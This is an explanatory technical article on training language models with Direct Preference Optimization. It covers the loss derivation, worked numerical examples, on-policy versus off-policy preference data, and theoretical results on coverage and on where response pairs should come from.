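# Training a language model with DPO: supervised fine-tuning, preference data, and on-policy and off-policy rounds

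## What DPO is and the order in which the steps are run

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) is a method for training a language model on preferences between responses. Each training example has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, and training makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the usual way to turn a raw language model into an assistant.

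Nathan Lambert says in *Lecture 6* of his course on RLHF that developers took until the autumn of 2023 to find data and settings that made DPO work well. Developers of many open models then adopted it. Among models from 2025, Lambert lists Olmo 3, SmolLM 3, Nemotron 3 and LFM2 as trained with DPO or a close variant. He thinks DPO produces a solid model but not the best one, and that most laboratories now have the engineers to run methods with higher peak performance.

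The DPO loss can be used with responses from any source. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists this as one of its advantages. A developer can sample responses from the model under training and pay for judgments on them, or download a public dataset of responses that other models wrote, which is much cheaper. Researchers disagree about whether the cheaper option works as well, for reasons that stem from how the loss is derived.

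### The stages before DPO

Training starts from a pretrained model, a network that has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a very large body of text. This model continues any text in a similar style. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers narrow its range of styles by collecting prompts with good example responses and training the model to reproduce those responses. The result is called the SFT model.

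From here on, we treat a language model as a policy, which is a probability distribution over responses. We write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. Its logarithm is the sum of the log-probabilities of the response's tokens, so a long response can easily have a log-probability of −50 or −500.

SFT trains a model to imitate examples, so it needs good ones. Rafailov and colleagues point out that people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an expert answer themselves. This is why developers turned to preferences. In RLHF, the SFT model produces two responses to each prompt and a person picks one. The developers then use these choices to train a reward model, a second network that gives any response a numerical score. Finally, they run reinforcement learning, usually with an algorithm called PPO. The policy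 generates responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm shifts the policy towards high scores. This requires several networks and constant sampling during training.

To get from choices to scores, RLHF needs an assumption about how people choose. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which each response has a hidden score $r^*(x,y)$ and the probability of preferring one response depends on the difference between two scores:

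$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing, and DPO depends on that fact. (A generalisation, the Plackett-Luce model, covers rankings of more than two responses.)

### Deriving the loss

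DPO begins with the same goal as RLHF. The policy should earn high reward without moving far from a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT checkpoint:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence measures how much two distributions differ. Here it is the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over responses sampled from the policy. The setting β controls how heavily this divergence is penalized. Without the penalty, the policy could shift toward responses that the reward model scores unreliably, or produce only one high-scoring answer.

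Both terms are averages over the policy's own responses, so they combine into one. Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{g(x,y)}\right], \qquad g(x,y) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

This looks like a KL divergence between the policy and the expression in the denominator. That expression does not sum to 1 over all responses, however, so it is not yet a distribution. Dividing it by its own sum, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, repairs this and adds only a term $-\log Z(x)$, on which the policy has no influence. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore the normalised denominator:

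$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy is the reference model with each response's probability reweighted according to its reward. When one response's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, the reweighting multiplies its odds against the other by about 2.7 if β = 0.1 and by about 1.1 if β = 1. If the reference model gives a response probability zero, its probability stays at zero whatever its reward.

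Nobody can compute this policy directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues instead solved the equation for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The troublesome term depends on the prompt and not on the response. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so when this expression goes into the Bradley-Terry model, the two copies of $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancel. What remains is the probability of a preference in terms of two policies, with no reward model in it. The last step puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$ and makes the observed choices as probable as possible. With $y_w$ for the chosen response and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the DPO loss is

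$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$ stands for the implicit reward, which is β times the log-ratio $\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. Two reward functions are equivalent if they differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt alone, because they imply the same preferences and the same best policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function has exactly one equivalent of the implicit form, provided the reference model gives every response some probability. Lambert's textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms* gives the full algebra.

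The goal is an average over responses that the policy writes, but the loss is an average over a dataset $\mathcal{D}$, which holds perhaps two responses per prompt. The two would lead to the same policy if the dataset covered all possible responses and training ran to the exact optimum. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about preference methods in general, which share an optimum in theory but would need full coverage and infinite computation to reach it. Lanchantin and colleagues note that with real datasets, a lower DPO loss does not guarantee a higher expected reward. The choice of responses in the dataset can therefore affect the result.

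### The gradient, and one pair worked through

Training changes the model's parameters θ along the negative gradient of the loss. The gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\, \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\, \big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The bracket on the right raises the likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front of it is a weight between 0 and 1 that is large when the implicit reward ranks the rejected response above the chosen one. Pairs that the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin contribute almost nothing to the update.

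Suppose β = 0.1 and, partway through training, the policy gives the chosen response a log-probability of −40, while the reference model gives it −42. The policy gives the rejected response −55, while the reference model gives it −50.

- The log-ratio of the chosen response is −40 − (−42) = 2, so its implicit reward is 0.2.
- The log-ratio of the rejected response is −55 − (−50) = −5, so its implicit reward is −0.5.
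- The margin between the two implicit rewards is 0.7.
- The loss is −log σ(0.7), about 0.40.
- The gradient weight is σ(−0.7), about 0.33.

At the first training step, the policy and the reference model are the same network, so every margin is zero, every pair has a loss of about 0.69, and every weight is 0.5. The margin of the pair above has since moved in the right direction, so its weight is now below 0.5. If the margin had instead moved to −0.7, the loss would be about 1.10 and the weight about 0.67.

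In the same example with β = 0.5, the margin would be 3.5 and the weight about 0.03, so the pair would have almost stopped contributing. With a larger β, the policy needs to move less from the reference model to reach a given margin, so it stays closer to that model. Rafailov and colleagues used a β of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarization.

The weight matters in practice. Rafailov and colleagues trained a baseline model to raise the probability of chosen responses and lower that of rejected ones, without the weight or a reference model. On summarization, it degenerated into repeating the word "when".

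DPO has a related weakness in that it can leave the chosen response less probable than it was before training. The loss depends only on the margin, so a policy that gave the chosen response a log-probability of −43 and the rejected one −58 would have log-ratios of −1 and −8, and the same loss of 0.40. Lambert describes it as a core issue of the method that both probabilities can fall, the rejected one faster, with the freed probability going to responses that appear nowhere in the data. *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for Hugging Face's training library TRL, likewise describes the margin as growing mainly through suppression of rejected responses. Because the loss alone doesn't show this, TRL logs the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected responses separately.

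The DPO loss takes only a few lines of code. It uses four log-probabilities per pair, one for each of the two responses under both the model being trained and the reference model. Since the reference model doesn't change during an ordinary run, a developer can compute its log-probabilities for the whole dataset beforehand and then remove it from memory. Lambert estimates that this halves peak memory use.

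### The original recipe and its shortcut

In Rafailov and colleagues' pipeline, the reference model generates two responses to each prompt, people label which one they prefer, and the policy is then trained on the resulting pairs with a chosen β. Tajwar and colleagues describe the same order as typical of the field, with SFT on good data for the task first and then preference pairs whose responses usually come from the SFT model.

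The same passage of the DPO paper shaped later practice by allowing for the reuse of public preference datasets, which developers prefer to generating responses and paying for labels. If the SFT model that produced such a dataset is available, the paper recommends starting from it and using it as the reference model. If not, it recommends fine-tuning a model on the dataset's chosen responses and starting DPO from that model. This brings the reference model closer to the one that wrote the data, but the match is only approximate, because the true source is unknown and the chosen responses are the preferred half of what it wrote.

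The instructions for the published DPO code recommend preference data "ideally from the same distribution as the SFT examples". According to the instructions, the SFT stage makes the preference data in-distribution for the policy before it learns from preferences.

The paper's three experiments used data of quite different origins.

In the first experiment, the task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2-large on reviews, sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and formed six pairs from each set of four. A sentiment classifier labelled the preferred continuation in each pair. DPO then trained the same model that had generated the continuations. It achieved higher reward than PPO at every distance from the reference model.

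The summarization experiment used human preferences that an earlier project had collected on outputs from a different but similarly trained SFT model. GPT-4, used as the judge, rated DPO's summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting.

For dialogue, the researchers used Anthropic's public dataset of 170,000 conversations, in which an unidentified large model wrote the responses. No SFT model was available, so they made one by fine-tuning Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on the chosen responses. DPO was the only computationally efficient method they tried that improved on the dataset's chosen responses, again with GPT-4 as judge.

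These 2023 results come from models with at most 6 billion parameters. They show that DPO can work on responses that the model being trained did not generate. They don't show how much using such responses reduces performance, because no task was tried with more than one source of data.

The shortcut has since become the obvious way to start using DPO. The first example in Hugging Face's documentation trains a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which a strong model rated other models' outputs. The example is a few lines of code and doesn't check whether the responses resemble what the Qwen model would write. The library uses the model from before DPO as the reference model unless the user supplies another. Experiments are needed to show whether training this way produces a much worse model.

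### On-policy or off-policy, offline or online

Researchers describe preference data with two pairs of terms, and often use one pair where they mean the other.

Preference data are on-policy when the responses come from the model being trained or a very recent checkpoint of it, and off-policy when they come from other models, people, or much older checkpoints.

The terms "offline" and "online" describe when the data is created. An offline dataset is complete before training starts and does not change. Developers create online data during training by sampling and labeling new responses.

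Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, keep the two apart. In their algorithm, sampling both responses from the current model makes the learning on-policy, and asking an AI judge about them on the spot makes it online. All four combinations exist:

| | Offline | Online |
|---|---|---|
| **On-policy** | Pairs from the SFT model, with labels collected once before training (on-policy at the first step) | New pairs from the current model at every step |
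| **Off-policy** | A public dataset of other models' responses | New pairs from a checkpoint that lags behind the model under training |

Combining online and off-policy training has a practical use. *Faster, More Efficient RLHF through Off-Policy Asynchronous Learning* proposes asynchronous RLHF, in which one process generates new responses while another trains on earlier ones. The responses are recent, but they are off-policy because an earlier version of the model generated them.

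The meanings of "off-policy" and "offline" vary between papers, so readers have to check each paper's definitions. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) calls responses the model generated before training "off-policy" and uses "offline" only for responses already in a dataset.

The responses that *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* calls "off-policy" are, by the definitions above, on-policy when training begins. Lanchantin and colleagues use "offline DPO" for training on samples that the starting model wrote, so their offline baseline does not represent training on a public dataset. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024), "online" means sampling from the current policy and "offline" means drawing from a fixed dataset. Their two versions use the same loss and settings and differ only in where the responses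 come from.

New responses are not always labelled with new judgments. A reward model's scores depend on the preferences its developers trained it on, which may be about another model's responses. Guo and colleagues observe that the reward model must then score text unlike anything in its training data. An AI judge that reads each new pair avoids this particular mismatch.

Offline DPO trains on one fixed dataset, and the term applies whoever wrote the responses. Iterative DPO repeats rounds of sampling from the current policy, labeling the samples, and training on them. Online DPO shortens the rounds so that new pairs are generated at every step or every few steps. Lanchantin and colleagues describe this range with $s$, the number of parameter updates between refreshes of the sampling model. Fully online training has $s = 1$, offline training has $s = \infty$, and they call the settings in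 between semi-online.

### Why a fixed dataset goes stale

Pairs sampled once from the SFT model are on-policy at the first step, because the policy and the SFT model are then identical. Each update moves the policy further from the SFT model. In the worked pair, the rejected response lost 5 units of log-probability, so the policy is about 150 times less likely to write it than the SFT model was, yet it remains in the dataset as if it were a typical output. The policy has also become more likely to write other responses, which have no preference judgments in the dataset.

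The training is meant to cause this drift. The best policy in the derivation differs from the reference model by the factor $e^{r/\beta}/Z(x)$, so as a run gets closer to that policy, the model's outputs must become less like the responses in its training data. A smaller β makes this difference larger.

Guo and colleagues distinguish two shifts that add up. The initial shift is the distance between the model that wrote the dataset and the policy at the start of training. SFT on the dataset's responses reduces this shift, which is why the DPO paper proposes it as a remedy. The gradual shift is the distance the policy moves during training, which preparation can't remove. Training on a public dataset involves both shifts, while training on pairs from the SFT model involves only the gradual one.

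In DPO, the penalty for moving away from the reference model constrains the policy less than the derivation suggests, because the loss measures log-ratios only on responses in the dataset. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) reports that DPO and related methods regularise the policy weakly once it has moved far from its starting distribution.

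Sampling new pairs from the current policy closes the gap again for a while, but each round can only compare responses that the model already produces. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, therefore describes online preference training as a way to reshape what a model does, with little ability to uncover good behaviour that the model rarely shows.

Running DPO in repeated rounds also requires choosing whether to keep the reference model fixed or refresh it between rounds. In the formal scheme of *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026), each round samples from the newest policy, but every update stays relative to the original reference. Lanchantin and colleagues sometimes keep the reference fixed and sometimes refresh it together with the sampling model. This choice changes the effect of β. If the reward stays the same and each round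 reaches its exact optimum, two rounds with a refreshed reference multiply the original probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ twice, which equals a single round at half the β. Refreshing the reference therefore lets the policy move further from the original model than the value of β suggests.

### The full loop

1. Take a pretrained model and fine-tune it on example responses to the kinds of prompt it should handle. Save the result as the SFT checkpoint.
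2. Make two copies of the checkpoint. Freeze one as the reference model; the other is the policy. If the preference data will come from a public dataset whose SFT model is unavailable, first fine-tune on the dataset's chosen responses and copy that model instead.
3. Choose a set of prompts and sample two or more responses to each from the current policy. The shortcut replaces this step and the next with a ready-made dataset.
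4. Have people, an AI judge or a reward model compare the responses, and store each prompt with one chosen and one rejected response.
5. Compute the log-probability of every stored response under the reference model.
6. Train the policy on the DPO loss, starting from β = 0.1 and a learning rate near 0.000001, the defaults in both the DPO paper and Hugging Face's library. Watch the log-probability of the chosen responses as well as the margin.
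7. Test the new policy on prompts it has not trained on. Stop here for offline DPO. For iterative DPO, decide whether to keep or refresh the reference model and return to step 3 with the new policy; for online DPO, make that return after every update or every few updates.

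## What theory says about where the response pairs should come from

Theorists measure the mismatch between the DPO loss and the goal behind it with coverage, which expresses how well the responses in the data represent those that the best policy would give. If a data source gives response $y$ with probability $\mu(y\mid x)$, a simple measure is the largest ratio between the best policy's probability and the source's:

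$$C = \max_{x,\,y}\; \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\mu(y\mid x)}$$

A large $C$ means poor coverage. At $C = 1$, the source gives each answer as often as the best policy does. Suppose the best policy gives one answer to a prompt half the time, but the source gives it once in 10,000 samples. Then $C$ is at least 5,000, and even 1,000 pairs for that prompt have about an 82% chance of not including the answer. A typical preference dataset has one pair per prompt. If the answer is missing, training for longer or labelling the pairs more carefully doesn't add a comparison in which it wins.

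### What offline DPO needs

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, proved that offline DPO needs global coverage, while a weaker form of coverage is enough for reinforcement learning. Global coverage means that the ratio above stays below some limit $C$ for every possible policy, not only the best one. Because a policy can put all its probability on any single response, the data source must give every response a probability of at least $1/C$. Language models do give every string of tokens some probability, but for a response with a log-probability of −500, $C$ would have to be at least $e^{500}$, which is too large for the guarantee to be useful.

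Their proof uses three responses. The reference model generates $y_1$ and $y_2$ with probability 1/2 each and never generates $y_3$, and all the pairs come from the reference model. If we cut the best policy's probabilities of $y_1$ and $y_2$ by a tenth and give the freed 10% to $y_3$, the implicit rewards of $y_1$ and $y_2$ both fall by about 0.01 when β = 0.1. Their difference and the DPO loss don't change, so no number of comparisons between $y_1$ and $y_2$ can rule out the altered policy. But $y_3$ may be gibberish, and the altered policy's KL divergence from the reference model is infinite.

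In RLHF, sampling from the policy prevents this. Once the policy starts to generate $y_3$, that response appears among the samples and the KL penalty lowers its probability again. Song and colleagues prove that if the reward model's scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$, the final policy's KL divergence from the reference model is at most $2R'/\beta$. The data then have to cover only the policies within that bound, a condition they call local coverage. For scores between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, the bound is 20, which is large enough that a policy within it can still be vastly more likely than the reference model to give certain responses.

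The analysis of online methods assumes that developers train the reward model once, on the same fixed pairs that DPO would use, and collect no preferences afterwards. The theorem therefore supports sampling from the policy during training, but it doesn't show that anyone has to label new pairs. Song and colleagues used this result to design HyPO, which keeps the DPO loss on fixed data and adds a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabelled samples. When they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5% and DPO 44.4%, with GPT-4 as judge. The divergence from the reference model was 49 for HyPO and 69 for DPO. HyPO still did worse than PPO, so DPO's lack of a KL penalty on fresh samples probably explains only part of the gap between DPO and reinforcement learning.

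### How each on-policy round improves the next

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analysed DPO itself, with new labels in every round. They work with a simplified language model. Each response has a list of $d$ numbers, its features $\phi(x,y)$, and the policy reweights the starting model $\pi_0$ according to them:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\, e^{\theta \cdot \phi(x,y)}$$

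Training changes only the weights θ, which start at zero. Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and some weights θ\* within distance $R$ of zero give the best policy exactly. The error of a trained policy is the distance between its weights and θ\*.

A pair of responses gives information about a feature only if the responses differ in it. Kim and colleagues therefore define coverage by variance. Their $C$ is the smallest number such that, in every direction of the feature space, the variance of the best policy's responses is at most $C$ times that of the sampled responses. If the best policy includes a worked example in half its answers and the starting model does so in one in 1,000, the variances are 0.25 and about 0.001, so $C$ is at least 250. This version of $C$ is never larger than the ratio of probabilities and can be much smaller.

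Their lower bound applies to any method that learns only from $n$ labelled pairs sampled from the starting model. In the worst case, the error can't fall faster than $\sqrt{C/n}$, so reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs. The square is the usual statistical effect of noisy labels, where halving the error takes four times as much data. The factor $C$ appears because few of the pairs contain the differences that matter. Their proof uses a starting model that rarely writes some of the responses that the best policy gives regularly.

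If a different model wrote the responses, the bound depends on that model's coverage instead of the starting model's. Responses have no advantage in the bound just because the model under training wrote them. Offline pairs from a stronger model could therefore be more useful than offline pairs from the model under training, provided they contain more of what the best policy would write.

The on-policy algorithm is a plain form of iterative DPO. Each round trains on its new batch alone, always relative to the original reference model. After the first batch, the weights are closer to θ\* than they were. Policies near θ\* write responses more like the best policy's, so the next batch has better coverage. A batch of the same size then locates θ\* more precisely, and the batch after that is better still. If $\delta_k$ is the distance from θ\* before a round and $C(\delta_k)$ is the worst coverage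 of any policy within that distance, the guarantee has the form

$$\delta_{k+1}^2 \;\approx\; \text{constant} \times \frac{C(\delta_k)}{n}$$

To see how quickly this shrinks, let coverage be $C(\delta) = e^{\delta}$, start at a distance of 6, and choose the batch size so that the squared distance after a round is $C(\delta)/100$:

| Round | Distance before | Coverage $C$ | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
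| 1 | 6 | 403 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 1.3 | 0.115 |
| 4 | 0.115 | 1.1 | 0.106 |

Sampling all four batches from the starting model would guarantee only a distance of about 1.0. Most of the gain comes in the second round. The fourth adds almost nothing because coverage is nearly perfect by then and only the batch size limits precision.

The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the precision, and each round needs about $C$ pairs, so the part of the total that depends on coverage is about $C \ln(1/\varepsilon)$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ignoring constants, coverage is multiplied by 100 for offline learning and by about 2.3 for on-policy DPO. With $C$ = 10,000, this part comes to a million pairs for offline learning and about 23,000 for on-policy DPO.

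Three things reduce this advantage. First, the on-policy total includes a term $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ that is not multiplied by $C$. In the worst case $C$ is about $e^R$, so a $C$ of 10,000 corresponds to an $R$ of about 9.2, and the term adds about 8,500 pairs at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.01 it adds about 850,000 and makes up most of the total, though the offline requirement is then 100 million. Second, if the starting model already covers the best policy well, $C$ is small and resampling can improve little. Third, a very poor starting model makes the first on-policy batch large, because that batch is sampled from the starting model and must itself contain about $C$ pairs.

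The comparison also depends on the measure of error. Near the optimum, the shortfall in the KL-regularised objective grows roughly as the square of the distance between weights, so a shortfall of ε takes on the order of $C/\varepsilon$ offline pairs. At ε = 0.1, the offline factor is then 10 rather than 100. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, proved an offline guarantee in which the number of pairs grows as $1/\varepsilon$, using data that cover only the best policy. Their method fits a model of the preferences and then computes the best policy for it, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to DPO directly.

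Wu and colleagues also showed that online learning needs no special exploration. Earlier algorithms with guarantees favored responses whose quality was uncertain, while theirs samples one response from the current best estimate and the other from the reference model. This works because the KL penalty keeps the best policy's probabilities within a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ of the reference model's when rewards lie between 0 and 1. That factor multiplies their online bound and is about 22,000 at β = 0.1, so the result is much weaker than it sounds at the settings developers use.

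Based on their analysis, Kim and colleagues suggest that the middle rounds can use smaller batches if coverage improves fast enough as the policy approaches its target. They recommend using most of the labels early, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when precision matters. Their experiments on summarization and chat also support using on-policy pairs.

### Two rounds with chosen data

The same analysis limits the case for constant resampling, because Kim and colleagues' second algorithm draws only half of each batch from the current policy. The other half comes from a fixed distribution that a developer can work out before training, using G-optimal design. This technique from the statistics of experiments selects inputs to make the largest prediction uncertainty as small as possible. The selection depends only on the features, so it requires no preferences and no knowledge of the best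 policy.

In the first round, the designed pairs vary in every direction of the feature space, so the estimate of θ\* is roughly right in all of them. The resulting policy therefore covers the best policy well. The second round samples half its pairs from this policy, and these bring the error down to the target. Each round needs on the order of $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$ pairs, and the coverage of the starting model has dropped out of the formula. (The error here counts each direction according to how much the best policy's responses vary in it.)

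Half of the responses in this scheme are off-policy, and these can all be generated before training begins. Refreshing the sampling policy once is enough. But the scheme is hard to carry out with a real language model, since the developer would have to know the relevant features and solve a design problem over all possible responses to every prompt. The paper leaves open whether one can avoid solving it for every prompt. Public preference datasets were not built with this kind of selection either. Their developers typically gathered responses from whichever models were available, which may or may not give good coverage.

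### What the chosen and rejected responses determine

The results so far concern how many pairs a learner needs. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, studied which policy DPO produces from a given dataset, regardless of where the responses came from. Their first theorem states that a gradient step on the DPO loss doesn't change the probability of a response that never appears in the data. A response that does appear gains probability if it wins more often in the data than the policy's implicit rewards predict, and loses probability if it wins less often. Even a very good response can therefore lose probability if its implicit reward is already too high. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* adds that the gradient signal is stronger when high-quality responses are frequent in the data.

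Their second theorem gives the optimum. Let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of the chosen responses and $\pi_l$ that of the rejected ones, and suppose that the two responses in a pair are independent draws from these distributions. If a pair consists of $y$ and $y'$, the odds that $y$ is the chosen one are $\pi_w(y)\,\pi_l(y')$ to $\pi_w(y')\,\pi_l(y)$. These are Bradley-Terry odds with $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ as the score, so the formula holds even if the people who made the choices didn't follow the Bradley-Terry model. The loss is lowest when the implicit reward equals that score up to a constant, which gives

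$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Suppose there are only two possible responses, A and B, and the reference model produces each half the time. Suppose also that A makes up 60% of the chosen responses and 40% of the rejected ones, and B makes up the rest.

- The ratio of chosen to rejected density is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 for A and 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.67 for B.
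- A's ratio is 2.25 times B's, which corresponds to A winning 69% of the comparisons between them.
- With β = 0.1 the exponent is 10, and $2.25^{10}$ is about 3,325.
- The policy therefore gives A about 99.97% of the time.

With β = 1, the policy would give A only 69% of the time. Because of the KL-regularised objective, a small β turns a moderate preference into near certainty.

Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve, and that the quality of the rejected ones often matters less. They argue that changing the rejected distribution where $\pi_w$ is small hardly affects the resulting policy. The trained policy can still be better on average than the chosen responses it learned from. In the example, A makes up 60% of the chosen responses but almost all of the trained policy's output. However, the formula can't favour a response that the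 data don't contain.

If one model wrote all the chosen responses and another wrote all the rejected ones, the ratio in the formula reflects every difference between the two models, including differences in length and style that nobody meant to teach.

### When DPO becomes supervised fine-tuning

Pan and colleagues then consider a mixed arrangement. The chosen responses come from a fixed source, such as expert writers or a stronger model, and the rejected responses are fresh samples from the current policy. They show that, for small β, the gradient is approximately

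$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} \;\approx\; \frac{\beta}{2}\, \nabla_\theta \Big( \underbrace{-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_w}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]}_{\text{SFT loss}} \;+\; \frac{\beta}{2}\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)\Big)$$

With a small β, the margins are near zero and every pair has a gradient weight of about one half. The part of the gradient from the rejected responses is then an average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ over the policy's own samples. That average is zero because the policy's probabilities sum to 1, so raising some must lower others. This leaves the gradient of SFT on the chosen responses, with a weak KL penalty.

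If the rejected responses come from the policy itself, we can replace $\pi_l$ with the policy in the formula for the optimum, which gives a policy proportional to $\pi_w^{1/(1+\beta)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\beta/(1+\beta)}$. In the two-response example with β = 0.1, this policy gives A about 59% of the time, close to A's 60% share of the chosen responses, compared with 99.97% when the rejected responses were fixed. As the policy comes to resemble the chosen responses, the fresh rejected responses do too, so the difference that was changing the policy disappears.

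The approximation holds only while the policy stays close enough to the reference model to keep the gradient weights near one half. It also doesn't describe ordinary on-policy DPO, in which the policy generates both responses and a labeller picks the better one. The chosen responses then improve along with the policy, so no fixed source limits the policy. Pan and colleagues found that the mixed arrangement and continued SFT scored similarly.

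### How well the assumptions hold

The chosen and rejected responses in a labelled pair are rarely independent. Usually a model samples two responses and a labeller picks the better one, so which response is rejected depends on which is chosen. Suppose that a model samples A and B equally often and that people prefer A 90% of the time. A is then 70% of the chosen responses and 30% of the rejected ones, counting the pairs in which both responses are the same. With β = 1, the formula of Pan and colleagues correctly predicts a shift towards A but underestimates it, giving A a probability of 84% when DPO's optimum is 90%. The formula fits better when developers take the chosen response from one model and the rejected response from another without comparing them.

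Kim and colleagues' guarantees for repeated rounds require Bradley-Terry preferences, which rule out cycles such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. With a cycle, no set of scores fits the choices and no response is best. Wu and colleagues extend their guarantees to such preferences by aiming for an equilibrium between two competing policies, but DPO doesn't compute that equilibrium. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) reports simulations with cyclic preferences in which repeated rounds of a DPO variant settled when on-policy sampling was weak and oscillated more as it grew stronger. On-policy data can therefore make training less stable when preferences are cyclic.

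Kim and colleagues also assume an exact labeller. If the labeller is an AI judge biased towards long answers, the same theorem implies fast convergence to a policy with the same bias. Refreshing the reference model between rounds can make such errors worse. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes how a policy trained on noisy preferences becomes the next reference model and carries its bias into the next objective. Kim and colleagues advise against refreshing because, even with perfect labels, the policy collapses over many rounds onto the single response with the highest reward.

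*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) drops the assumption that the model can represent the best policy exactly. DPO then finds the closest fit the model can represent, weighting each comparison by how often it occurs in the data. In the paper's example, three responses have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the reference model gives them equally often. The policy has a single parameter, which can make the first response more likely only by making the second less likely. If most of the data compare the first response with the third, the first usually wins, so DPO makes it more likely and the second, which is the best, less likely. The resulting policy has a lower average reward than the reference model.

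The example has unlimited, correct labels and perfect coverage. If all three comparisons were equally common, the same policy would move towards the best response. The proof holds for a large β, which keeps the policy near its starting point, and the policy in the example has one parameter, while a real network has billions. But a real network also has to handle vastly more responses, so the mix of comparisons in a dataset could matter in practice even where coverage is good.

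Real networks also generalise between responses, which weakens the pessimistic results about fixed datasets. Pan and colleagues' theorem on absent responses assumes that training can adjust each response's log-ratio independently. In a network, an update that makes one polite, correct answer more likely also affects thousands of similar answers.

Song and colleagues simulated both situations. In the first simulation, 100 responses shared 16 features, and DPO trained on 10,000 comparisons among 50 of them. The best response was not among the 50, but its probability rose while that of the chosen responses fell. A model can therefore improve even as the chosen responses become less likely, which developers usually take as a warning sign. In the second simulation, 500 responses shared no features, and the data covered half of them. DPO again moved probability to responses outside the data, but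 regardless of their quality, so it could favour a bad unseen response over the best one.

When training lowers the probability of the responses in the dataset, that probability moves to responses outside it. Whether it moves to good ones depends on the features the two groups share. A public dataset can therefore improve a model even if the model would never write any of the responses in it, as long as the features that separate the chosen responses from the rejected ones also separate the model's own good responses from its bad ones.

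## Experiments on the supervised stage and the reference model

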